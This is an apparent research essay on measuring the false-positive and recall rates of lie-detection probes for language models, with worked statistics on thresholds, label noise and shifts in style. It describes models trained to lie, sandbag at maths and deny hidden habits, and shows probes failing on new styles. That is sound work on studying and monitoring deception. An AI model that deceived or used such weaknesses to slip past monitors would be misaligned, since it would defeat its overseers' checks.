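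A paired bootstrap handles both cases. It resamples whole responses with both detectors' scores attached, resets both thresholds from the same resampled honest responses, and records the difference in recall. *pROC*, a package for the statistical language R, resamples this way when it compares the areas under two curves. By default it rebuilds both curves 2,000 times, keeping the size of each group fixed. The function documented in pROC's *Compare two ROC curves* can also test for a difference in sensitivity at a chosen specificity. *Comparison of two correlated ROC curves at a given specificity or sensitivity* (2016) notes that many researchers compare only the areas, although a particular specificity may be what matters. The paired bootstrap is still weak in the extreme tail, and this weakness now affects two thresholds.

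### Picking the best layer, seed or probe

A researcher building a probe can choose from many versions. The probe can read any of dozens of layers, and a probe with nonlinear parts also depends on the random seed that sets its starting weights. If the researcher tests every version on one sample and reports the best recall, that figure will be too high, because chance partly determines which version scores best on that sample.

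In the normal example, with 200 lies and 1,000 honest responses, the standard error of recall is 4.8 percentage points. If ten layers all have a true recall of 75% at a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, the highest measured recall among them will be about 82% on average. With 100 such layers, it will be about 87%. When all the layers score the same responses, their errors are correlated, which shrinks this overestimate; a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

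Part of that luck comes from the threshold. A layer whose threshold happened to be too low catches more lies, so it is more likely to be chosen. By the variance formula, threshold error accounts for 60% of the variance in this example, so the best of ten layers would have a true false-positive rate of about 1.4% on average instead of 1%. Measuring recall on new lies with the same threshold won't correct this. After choosing a layer, the researcher should set its threshold again using honest responses that weren't used to choose it, and then measure recall on new lies.

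Cooney and colleagues used about 3,000 validation samples to choose among layers, classifier types and classifier settings, then measured performance on about 5,000 other samples with different questions and system prompts.

The Gemini study of cyber-misuse probes by Kramár and colleagues shows how much choosing the best seed can appear to improve a probe. They trained each probe architecture from 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test error by 0.008 on average, on a scale where their probes mostly scored between 0.02 and 0.09. For one architecture, it slightly raised the error. If they had picked the best seed on the test data itself, the average improvement would have appeared to be 0.021, nearly three times as large. Some of that difference may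 be real, since the validation data came from a different distribution and may have been a poor guide to test performance. But a researcher who looked only at the test data couldn't tell how much of it was luck.

Putting an error bar on a selected seed is difficult for the same reason that the bootstrap fails on a sample maximum: resampling the 100 seeds produces the same winner most of the time. Kramár and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the seeds' validation and test errors, drew 100 artificial seeds from it, picked the best, and repeated this 20,000 times. The intervals were wide. Their chosen probe beat one from AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, in only 51% of the draws. They passed over a version with a slightly lower test error (2.50% against 2.64%) because its error bars were much larger, and they give large error bars as a reason they couldn't recommend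 a single architecture.

These intervals show how much the result would change with another 100 seeds, but not with another test set. The intervals for the language models that Kramár and colleagues used as classifiers cover only variation from the test set. Neither kind accounts for variation in the validation examples used to set the probes' thresholds. Those examples include more than 8,000 ordinary prompts, so the omission probably matters less for the probes than it would for a lie detector calibrated on 1,000 responses.

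*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used a much smaller sample to select the deception probe that worked best on average. It took 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets and excluded these 150 responses from the evaluation. The paper did not use this sample to set a threshold, and it would have been far too small for that, since one false alarm among 25 honest responses is already a 4% false-positive rate. The sample is workable for ranking probes by AUROC, but the results are noisy. With 25 responses of each kind and an AUROC near 0.7, the standard error is about 0.07 on each dataset.

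The chosen probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing its results there gave 0.797, which the paper rightly presents as a ceiling. To see how much of that gain would carry over, the researchers split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of 16 probes on one half, and ranked them again on the other. The winner came first again in 45% of cases and in the top three in 67%. Chance would put it first in only 6%, so the probes do differ, but the choice of the best one is unstable. A ranking by recall at a 1% false-positive rate would probably be even less stable, because it depends on so few scores from honest responses.

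### What to report with a recall figure

Error bars on lie-detection results can include different sources of error, so a paper has to specify which ones. The error bars in Cooney and colleagues' results are standard errors across the models they tested. Each model had its own threshold, so the spread between models reflects some of the threshold error. It doesn't reflect any error that all the models share, as would happen if the Alpaca questions were unusually easy to answer without raising the score. One of their test sets also has only two models, and a standard error calculated from two values is very unreliable.

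A report that gives a recall figure should also give the number of honest responses used to set the threshold, the number of lies, the exact threshold rule, and an interval that accounts for sampling error in both groups. If the researcher chose among several layers, seeds or probes, the report should say how many there were and what data the researcher used to choose. For the normal example, this statement would be enough: "The detector caught 150 of 200 lies (75%) at a threshold equal to the tenth-highest score of 1,000 honest responses. The 95% interval is 65% to 84%, from a bootstrap that resampled both groups and reset the threshold each time. We chose the layer from ten candidates, using a separate set of responses." With only 100 honest responses, the report should add that the highest score alone set the threshold, and that the bootstrap can't show how much lower recall might be.

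## Honest responses that are repeated, mislabelled or unlike those in use

The intervals so far assume that the honest negatives are independent, are really honest, and resemble the responses the detector will score in use. Test sets often break all three assumptions. Repeated responses make the intervals too narrow, but a researcher can widen them to compensate. Mislabelled or unrepresentative responses are a more serious problem, because they bias the estimated false-positive rate and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias.

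### Many answers to few prompts

If a researcher asks a model the same question ten times and gets the same answer every time, the ten responses carry no more information than one. Answers to the same prompt are rarely identical, but they are often similar.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. For false alarms, count each honest response as 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The intraclass correlation *r* is then the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. With *m* honest responses to each prompt and *n* in total, the observed false-positive rate has variance

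(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The first factor is the binomial variance. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect, and it has the same form as the correction for correlated tokens within a response. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Cooney and colleagues' test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 responses to trivia questions, with one honest response and one lie per question. The roughly 2,500 honest responses each answer a different question, but they share only 64 system prompts that encourage honesty, or about 39 responses per prompt. If the correlation *r* between responses with the same prompt were 0.05 (an assumed value), the design effect would be 1 + 38 × 0.05 = 2.9, and the 2,500 responses would be worth about 860 independent ones. With 25 false alarms, the 95% interval for the true false-positive rate would then run from about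 0.45% to 1.9%, instead of the 0.65% to 1.5% expected if all 2,500 were independent.

Each additional response to the same prompts adds less to the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of prompts divided by *r*, or 1,280 here. Doubling the responses per prompt would raise it from 860 to about 1,030, while doubling the number of prompts would raise it to about 1,720. Cooney and colleagues' separate set for tuning the detectors has about 3,000 responses but only ten honesty-inducing prompts. If half of those responses are honest, the same correlation would give those 1,500 an effective sample size of less than 180.

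### The correlation between false alarms

The *r* in this formula is the correlation between false alarms, which can be very different from the correlation between scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the scores of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses, the correlation between their false alarms is only about 0.05. At a threshold that flags 0.1%, it is about 0.014, because even a prompt that raises scores somewhat will rarely raise two of them above such a high threshold.

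However, assuming that scores are normally distributed may be too optimistic. Suppose one of the 64 prompts asks for an unusual persona, and the detector flags 64% of the honest responses to it and nothing else. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but *r* is about 0.64, the design effect is about 25, and the 2,500 responses provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. Conversely, if some prompts lower scores a lot and none raises them, the scores are strongly correlated but the false alarms may be almost uncorrelated.

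A simple check is to count how many prompts the false alarms come from. If 25 false alarms were independent, they would typically come from about 21 of the 64 prompts. With *r* = 0.05, they would come from about a dozen, assuming the prompts' false-positive rates follow a beta distribution. If they all come from two or three prompts, the binomial interval is badly wrong.

A researcher can get an interval without estimating *r* by resampling whole prompts. Each bootstrap round draws 64 prompts with replacement and keeps every honest response to each one, so a prompt drawn twice contributes all its responses twice. If the same responses are used to set the threshold, each round also resets it. For recall, the researcher resamples whole lie-inducing prompts in the same way. A known weakness of this method is that when one prompt causes all the false alarms, about 37% of rounds leave it out and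 show none. No round can include an odd prompt that the researcher never wrote, either.

The data should also be split into calibration and test samples by prompt. A random split of individual responses puts answers to the same prompt in both samples, so the test provides little information about performance on new prompts.

### Lies among the honest responses

Suppose a calibration sample of 1,000 responses labelled honest contains ten unnoticed lies, and the detector scores all ten above the other 990. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is then the tenth-highest score, which belongs to a lie. The detector flags the ten lies and no honest responses, but the researcher records a false-positive rate of 1%. In the earlier example with normal scores, where lies average 3 standard deviations above honest responses, the highest of 990 honest scores is usually about 3.2 standard deviations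 above the honest average. A threshold above that score would catch at most about 42% of lies, compared with 75% at a true false-positive rate of 1%.

Usually only some of the unnoticed lies score that high. If *c* is the share of lies in the calibration sample, *R* is recall and α is the target, a large sample puts the threshold where

(1 − *c*)*f* + *cR* = α.

The lies account for some of the flagged responses that the target allows, so the true false-positive rate *f* ends up below the target. This table gives the equation's solutions for the normal example with a 1% target.

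| Lies among the "honest" responses | True false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 20% |

Lies mislabelled as honest affect a better detector more, because it gives more of them high scores. Smaller amounts of this contamination matter when the target false-positive rate is stricter. At a target of 0.1%, a single lie per thousand responses lowers recall from 46% to 41%. Testing the threshold on a second sample with the same contamination won't reveal the problem, since with a 1% target, about 1% of the responses labelled honest will score above the threshold in that sample too.

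Honest responses mislabelled as lies affect the measured recall directly. If a third of the responses labelled as lies are really honest and score like other honest responses, a detector that catches 75% of real lies will appear to catch about 50%.

### How often labels are wrong

There is evidence that far more than 1% of the labels in datasets are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined Harm Pressure Choice, a part of Liars' Bench that uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. It counts a response as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question sounds dangerous. They asked a model trained to be helpful without refusing whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct. Among responses from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

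A wrong answer key doesn't always make the honesty label wrong, because a model that believes the marked answer and gives it both times is honest even if the answer is false. The checking model can also make mistakes, although manual spot-checks of the underlying questions found a similarly high error rate. Cooney and colleagues say they're uncertain how much the problem affects detection results. But if only one in thirteen of the disputed "honest" responses were actually a high-scoring lie, those lies would be enough to fill the top 1% of scores used to set a 1% threshold.

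Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, report a similar problem with about 200,000 responses. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a changed answer as a possible lie. When GPT-5 then judged the responses with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. In one category, where a model judges text differently if it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels changed. Part of the reason is that models change their answers at random, and the first labelling method counted a random change as flattery if it happened to agree with the user.

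The revised labels are also uncertain, and Hopkins and colleagues write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels". GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples the annotator checked, but on only seven of ten explanations that misstated the model's reasoning. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from 35% to 93%.

### Why careful checking may not settle a label

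More careful annotation would fix random errors and bad answer keys. Smith and colleagues argue that it would still leave some labels in doubt, because labelling a response deceptive makes a claim about what the model believes and intends. They give three reasons why such claims are hard to establish.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar. To tell a reflex from a strategy, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener is likely to believe.

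Roleplay can also make labels doubtful. In an example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but included stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, though the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise with no one to deceive.

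Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They take this as a sign that Gemini believed the prompt, which would make its false statement honest. But after MASK prompts, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity.

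One way round these problems is to count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, whatever its intention, as Cooney and colleagues do. Smith and colleagues think this helps, but point out that reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs still raise the same questions. Another option is to read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. That works when the model spells out its plan, but any deception it doesn't spell out gets labelled as benign. Those responses would then be counted among the honest negatives, and any with high scores would push the threshold up.

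This argument is weaker for setting a threshold than for measuring recall, because we can accept that most answers to everyday instructions are honest without a theory of machine belief. However, a 1% threshold depends on the least typical answers. For example, a model asked for a restaurant review might claim that it ate there, and people may disagree about whether that is a lie, a fiction or a convention of the genre.

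Only a few of the highest-scoring responses set the threshold, so someone can read them all. With 1,000 responses and a 1% target, reading the top 20 or 30 would catch most of the lies mislabelled as honest that affect the threshold. But a reader who knows these are possible false alarms may be too quick to call them lies, and removing honest responses by mistake lowers the threshold and raises the true false-positive rate. Mixing the top responses with randomly chosen ones and hiding the scores reduces this bias. Some studies also allow a third label. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o classify responses as deceptive, truthful or ambiguous. Leaving out ambiguous responses gives cleaner groups, but a detector in use has to score them too, so its false-positive rate may be higher than the measured one.

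### Lost ranking and a misplaced threshold

Even with perfect labels, a threshold that suits one kind of response may not suit another, for two reasons. All the scores may shift together, which leaves the ranking of lies and honest responses intact but puts the threshold in the wrong place. Or the detector may no longer separate the two groups well, in which case no threshold works. The table compares the two problems, using the normal example and a threshold of 2.33.

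| Change in the new data | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Lies caught | Lies caught after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Lies score 2 lower | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 9% |

A misplaced threshold can be corrected using honest responses from the new data. If the detector no longer ranks lies above honest responses, a better detector is needed. The false-positive rate alone may not reveal this problem, as the last row shows.

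The transfer results from Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI mostly concern detectors' failure to rank lies above honest replies on new data. They tested detectors on DolusChat, in which each query comes with one truthful and one deceptive reply. One detector was trained on DolusChat itself, and others on MASK or on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements. They set each detector's threshold to reach a chosen recall on the DolusChat data, so the threshold already suited the new data. A high false-positive rate therefore means that many honest replies scored higher than the lowest-scoring lies the detector had to catch to reach that recall.

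These thresholds held recall at 90%, so the rates don't directly show what would happen at a fixed false-positive rate. The last column below gives a rough conversion, which assumes that scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Model and training data | Honest replies flagged at 90% recall | Rough recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, DolusChat | 0.3% | 96% |
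| Llama 70B, MASK | 3.7% | 77% |
| Llama 70B, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 51% |
| Qwen 32B, DolusChat | 1.9% | 85% |
| Qwen 32B, MASK | 43% to 67% | 7% to 19% |

The false-positive rate can depend on who wrote the text as well as on its subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on replies that people or other companies' models had written, then applied it to replies from the model under test. With Llama 8B and a high recall target, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Training it on the model's own replies lowered the false-positive rate.

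### Style changes and Kumar's pressure test

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found an even greater loss of ranking just from changing the style of the models' answers. He trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. On ordinary text, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. He then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

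With four of the styles added to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the largest. Sarcasm was the hardest of those four, at about 0.93. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data. This is partly right, but the second experiment also read a different layer of the largest model, where the probe scored 0.921 on the same four styles without the extra training. Most of the improvement from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added about 0.06. Four held-out styles are also a very small sample, however many responses each one has.

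Kumar's data also raise doubts about what the probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these from the honest examples as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for the two models he checked. A threshold that flags 1% of the honest examples must therefore flag at least 80% of these correct answers, which are false positives if a correct answer counts as honest. Kumar allows that the probes may detect an intention to deceive, but they may simply detect the instruction.

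### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors transfer to models whose lying comes from training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden habits, such as assuming that the user is female or deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny having them. The thresholds were still set on Alpaca with a target false-positive rate of 1%, except for the judge's, which was fixed. For the probe based on Apollo Research's design, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on Varied Deception to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, and AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

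The gap between recall and the false-positive rate equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. That gap shrank from 70 percentage points to 4. A detector with a 4-point gap could catch 5% of lies and flag 1% of honest responses, or catch 44% and flag 40%, since both have the same balanced accuracy.

The drop could come almost entirely from the probe ranking lies above honest responses less reliably, rather than from the Alpaca threshold. At the probe's AUROC of 0.75, and assuming normal scores, a threshold that flags exactly 1% of honest responses catches 8.5% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best possible threshold would reach 0.68, but it would flag about 32% of honest responses. The probe may therefore have done about as well as its ranking allowed at a strict threshold.

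The probe that uses the question "did you lie in the last message?" had the same AUROC on these models, 0.75, but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If scores were normally distributed, that accuracy would require flagging about 13% of honest responses. Either the threshold flagged far more honest responses than the 1% target, or an unusual number of lies received the very highest scores. Reporting the false-positive rate on this test's honest responses, alongside the Alpaca target, would show which explanation is correct.

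Training isn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model a system prompt describing the user's gender and telling it to deny knowing it, the Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. That probe seems to transfer poorly to this kind of lie, whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe still reached 0.85 with the prompted model, so its decline on the trained versions seems to come from the training.

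### General chat or matched controls

Alpaca answers are easy to obtain, varied and mostly honest, and they resemble much of what an assistant writes in ordinary use. Using them also makes results from different papers easier to compare. But they differ from lies in many ways besides honesty. A probe that reacts to roleplay, pressure or talk of secrets can catch most of the lies in a test without flagging Alpaca answers, yet flag every honest response written under the same conditions as the lies.

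*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a replication of the Apollo probe on the Roleplaying dataset, with a threshold set on 1,000 Alpaca answers. Recall was 86.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 73.2% in Cooney and colleagues' corrected replication. In both cases, the 1% is the share of Alpaca answers flagged, so neither recall figure would change if the probe also flagged 20% of the honest answers in Roleplaying. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds for their agent probes on neutral turns, and honest turns written under pressure may have a different false-positive rate.

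Matched controls are honest responses from the same setting as the lies. For the models that secretly assume the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions about things the model doesn't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. If a detector flags the model's denials that it knows the user's gender but not its denials about hair colour, it is detecting more than the form of the answer. The best controls would differ from the lies only in being honest. Varied Deception comes close, since each question has an honest answer and a lie. But the two come from different system prompts, so a detector could score well by recognising the prompt. Honest answers given under lie-inducing prompts would be a harder test, and Kumar's results suggest that some probes would fail it.

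But matched controls are scarce. Even with no false alarms in 80 control questions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 4.5%. Matched controls are also harder to label, because a response written under pressure to lie is more likely to be ambiguous. A threshold set only on these controls may be needlessly strict for ordinary conversation, where it would miss lies that a lower threshold could catch.

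The right choice of honest responses depends on what the false-positive rate should describe. A study that aims to predict the number of false alarms in use should test honest responses in the same mix as those in use. Suppose 95% of honest responses are ordinary chat, of which the detector flags 1%, and 5% come from high-pressure settings, where it flags 20%. The overall rate is then 1.95%, and the high-pressure group produces just over half of the false alarms. A study that aims to show that a detector responds to lying itself should report the false-positive rate on matched honest responses. A study can set its threshold on general chat and report the false-positive rate on both groups without extra calibration data.

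### A large sample of the wrong responses

Suppose a detector's threshold flags 1% of Alpaca answers but 4% of honest responses in use. With ten false alarms in 1,000 Alpaca answers, the 95% interval for the Alpaca false-positive rate is 0.48% to 1.8%. With 100 in 10,000, it narrows to 0.81% to 1.2%, and with 1,000 in 100,000 it would be about 0.94% to 1.06%. All three intervals exclude 4%, and the largest sample gives the most misleading impression of accuracy.

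The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a larger sample reduces only the variance. Here the bias is 3 percentage points, while the standard error with 1,000 Alpaca answers is only about 0.3 points. Collecting more Alpaca answers would therefore barely improve the estimate of the rate in use. If the researcher instead checked 300 honest responses from actual use and found 12 false alarms, the interval would be 2.1% to 6.9%, which is wide but excludes 1%.

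## Ways to set a threshold when honest responses are few

Researchers often have few honest responses from a detector's actual use, so they may have to set the threshold with only a few hundred. They can raise the threshold to leave a margin for error, assume the scores follow a particular distribution, collect more responses, or make a weaker claim. All the guarantees below require the honest responses to be independent and to resemble those the detector will score in use.

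### The Neyman-Pearson order-statistic rule

Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit and makes the other as small as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a version that works with any detector that produces scores. The researcher chooses a target false-positive rate α and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds α. A common tolerance is 5%. The rule then has four steps:

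1. Score *n* honest responses that played no part in training the detector, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. For each rank *k*, calculate the chance that the true rate exceeds α when the threshold is the *k*-th highest score. This is P(*X* ≤ *k* − 1), where *X* is a binomial count with *n* trials and probability α.
3. Find the largest *k* for which that chance is at most δ.
4. Flag new responses that score strictly above the *k*-th highest score.

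The formula in the second step follows from the Beta distribution of the true rate. With 1,000 honest responses and a 1% target, the true rate has a 2.9% chance of exceeding the target if the threshold is the fifth-highest score and a 6.6% chance if it is the sixth-highest, so the rule puts the threshold at the fifth. The true rate then averages 0.5%.

That margin lowers recall. In the example with normal scores, where lies average 3 standard deviations above honest responses, recall is 75% at a true false-positive rate of 1% and 66% at 0.5%. The threshold still varies from sample to sample, so the true rate would usually fall between 0.16% and 1.0%, and recall between 52% and 75%.

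The rule needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) honest responses. That is 299 for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target, the same minimums as for a test with no false alarms. With 290 responses, it is therefore better to collect nine more before trying a more complicated method. With 299, only the highest score qualifies as a threshold, and the actual false-positive rate averages 0.33%, at which recall is 61%. The fifth-highest score qualifies once there are 913 responses.

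Tong, Feng and Li tested the rule on 1,000 simulated datasets with normally distributed scores and a target false-positive rate of 5%. The rule kept the true rate below the target in at least 95% of the datasets. Choosing the threshold so that the observed rate matched the target kept the true rate below it in only about half of them, even when cross-validation was used to average the observed rate over five parts of the data.

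Their full algorithm also trains the detector, using half of the honest responses. A researcher with 1,000 honest responses would have 500 left to set the threshold, and the rule would choose the second-highest score. The true false-positive rate would average 0.4%, with recall of about 64%. If the detector was trained on other data, all 1,000 can be used to set the threshold.

### Conformal thresholds

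A conformal threshold is less cautious, because its guarantee covers only the average rate. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, works out what it guarantees for a single sample. The method gives each new response a p-value,

*p* = (number of honest scores at or above the new score + 1) / (*n* + 1),

and flags the response if *p* is at most α. With 1,000 honest scores and a 1% target, it flags anything above the tenth-highest score.

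Vovk proves that a conformal threshold also limits the true false-positive rate for the particular sample used to set it, but at a level above the nominal target. The limit comes from the same binomial probabilities as the order-statistic rule. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate is below 1.6% with 95% confidence. The conformal and Neyman-Pearson methods both use one of the observed scores as the threshold and differ only in which rank they choose for a given target. With the same 1,000 scores, the fifth-highest is the conformal threshold for a nominal target of 0.5% and the Neyman-Pearson threshold for a target of 1%.

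The better rank depends on how many thresholds the researcher will set. A researcher who calibrates a separate detector for each of 31 models, as Cooney and colleagues did, can expect false-positive rates above and below the target to partly cancel in an average over models. With only one detector to deploy, there is more reason to leave a margin by setting a stricter threshold, even though it catches fewer lies.

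*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) uses the average guarantee for a detector that looks for hidden signals in generated text. The calibration data contained 16,384 outputs in 512 groups, and the researchers took one score from each group instead of treating all the outputs as independent. The threshold is the highest of these 512 scores, so the chance that a new example without a signal exceeds it is at most 1/513, or 0.19%. For that particular threshold, however, the 95% upper limit on its true false-positive rate is 0.58%.

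In small samples, leaving out the two ones added in Vovk's formula can raise the average error rate above α. Simić defines the p-value without them and states that the rate still stays below α. But with 100 honest scores and a 1% target, his version flags a new honest response if at most one old score is at least as high, which happens with probability 2/101, about twice the target.

Other distribution-free bounds are valid but much looser. Vovk's simple bound adds √(−ln δ / 2*n*) to the nominal rate. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, it adds 3.9 percentage points, so the upper limit on the true rate for a nominal 1% threshold is 4.9%, compared with 1.6% from the exact calculation. Guaranteeing a true rate below 1% takes about 15,000 honest responses with Vovk's bound and 299 with the exact calculation. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a similar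 bound for calibrating a safety detector, with the same 4.3-point margin as Simić's.

A researcher can also apply either method separately to different kinds of response. Vovk notes that a method with a 5% error rate overall may have a rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, and he calculates p-values within each category to prevent this. If the researcher treats short and long responses separately, each group needs its own 299 honest responses for a 1% target with 95% confidence.

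*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several such frameworks and finds that calibrating a single threshold is simple and effective. It adds that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works. Calibration can control the false-positive rate even when a detector can't tell lies from honest responses.

### Assuming a shape for the scores

With fewer than 299 honest responses, no threshold set at one of their scores can guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Tong and colleagues give a lung cancer example in which a 5% target would need 59 patients with the rarer of two cancer types, but the dataset had only 31. They assume that the data are normally distributed, so the threshold depends on the mean and spread of all the scores instead of the few highest ones.

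The simplest parametric method treats the honest scores as normal, estimates their mean and standard deviation, and puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for a 1% false-positive rate, or 3.09 for 0.1%. If the scores really are normal, this method needs far fewer honest responses than the sample quantile does. At the 0.1% target, the threshold's standard error is 0.24 standard deviations with 100 honest responses, compared with 0.30 for the sample quantile with 1,000 honest responses.

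Adding a margin gives the same kind of guarantee as the order-statistic rule. With 100 normally distributed scores from honest responses, a threshold 2.68 sample standard deviations above the sample mean keeps the true false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and recall in the example is about 63%. For a 0.1% target, the multiplier is 3.54 and recall is about 29%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the scores aren't normal. If they followed an exponential distribution, the first of these thresholds would flag about 2.5% of honest responses instead of less than 1%. The second would flag about 1.1%, more than ten times its target. A hundred scores can reveal strong skew, but they contain almost no information about the top 0.1%, where the normality assumption matters most.

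### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme-value theory makes a weaker assumption, about the upper tail only. Choose a high score *u* as a cut-off, and call the amount by which a score exceeds it the excess. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once *u* is high enough. If *p*ᵤ is the share of honest responses above *u*, then for any *t* above *u*,

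P(*S* > *t*) ≈ *p*ᵤ(1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are. The shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out: it's positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Setting the right-hand side equal to the target α and solving for *t* gives the threshold:

*t* = *u* + (σ/ξ)((*p*ᵤ/α)^ξ − 1),

or *t* = *u* + σ ln(*p*ᵤ/α) when ξ is zero.

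Suppose a researcher has 1,000 honest responses and wants a 0.1% threshold. The top 5% gives 50 excesses. If the scores are standard normal, the cut-off is about 1.645, and the excesses have a mean of 0.42 and a variance of 0.14. A generalised Pareto distribution with that mean and variance has σ = 0.47 and ξ = −0.13. The ratio *p*ᵤ/α is 50, so

*t* = 1.645 + (0.47/−0.13)(50^(−0.13) − 1) = 3.09,

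which is the correct threshold for normal scores.

The shape is negative even though a normal distribution has no upper limit. Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the shape for normal data approaches zero so slowly that it is negative in practice. Using the theoretical limit of zero here would be a mistake, because it puts the threshold at 3.28 and lowers recall from 46% to 39%.

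A real sample wouldn't give exactly these estimates. Belzile and Davison give the large-sample variance of the estimated shape, which is (1 + ξ)² divided by the number of excesses. With 50 excesses, the standard error is 0.12, so a 95% range for the shape runs from about −0.37 to 0.11. The next table shows the effect on the threshold if the mean excess stays at 0.42.

| Estimated shape | Threshold | True rate for normal scores | Recall |
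|---|---|---|---|
| −0.37 | 2.83 | 0.23% | 57% |
| −0.13 | 3.09 | 0.10% | 46% |
| 0 | 3.28 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 0.11 | 3.46 | 0.03% | 32% |

At a 0.1% false-positive target, extrapolating with a tail model gives a threshold with a standard error of about 0.21, including errors in the cut-off and scale. Without a tail model, the threshold would be the highest of the 1,000 scores, which has a standard deviation of 0.35. At a 1% target, extrapolation helps much less, lowering the standard error only from 0.12 to 0.10, because ten scores already lie above the threshold.

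#### Where the tail model goes wrong

A high cut-off leaves few excesses, which makes the estimates noisy, but a low one biases them by including ordinary scores that don't follow the tail formula. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the cut-off and recommend at least about 20 excesses. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 excesses, which would take 1,500 honest responses.

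A good fit to the observed excesses doesn't show that the estimated shape is right. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalised Pareto distributions to toxicity scores for text from language models. With 2,000 prompts and 100 excesses, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject either fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. In an extrapolation by a factor of 50, as in the example above, a shape of 0.97 would put the threshold more than twice as far above the cut-off as a shape of 0.69 would, for the same scale.

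Zhou's scores were also probabilities, and some piled up near 1, which distorted the fits. After he converted them to log-odds, the estimated shape parameters at a higher cut-off were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. For a probe trained by logistic regression, this means fitting the tail to the raw score *w · h* plus any constant, not to the probability. Order statistics don't have this problem because the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

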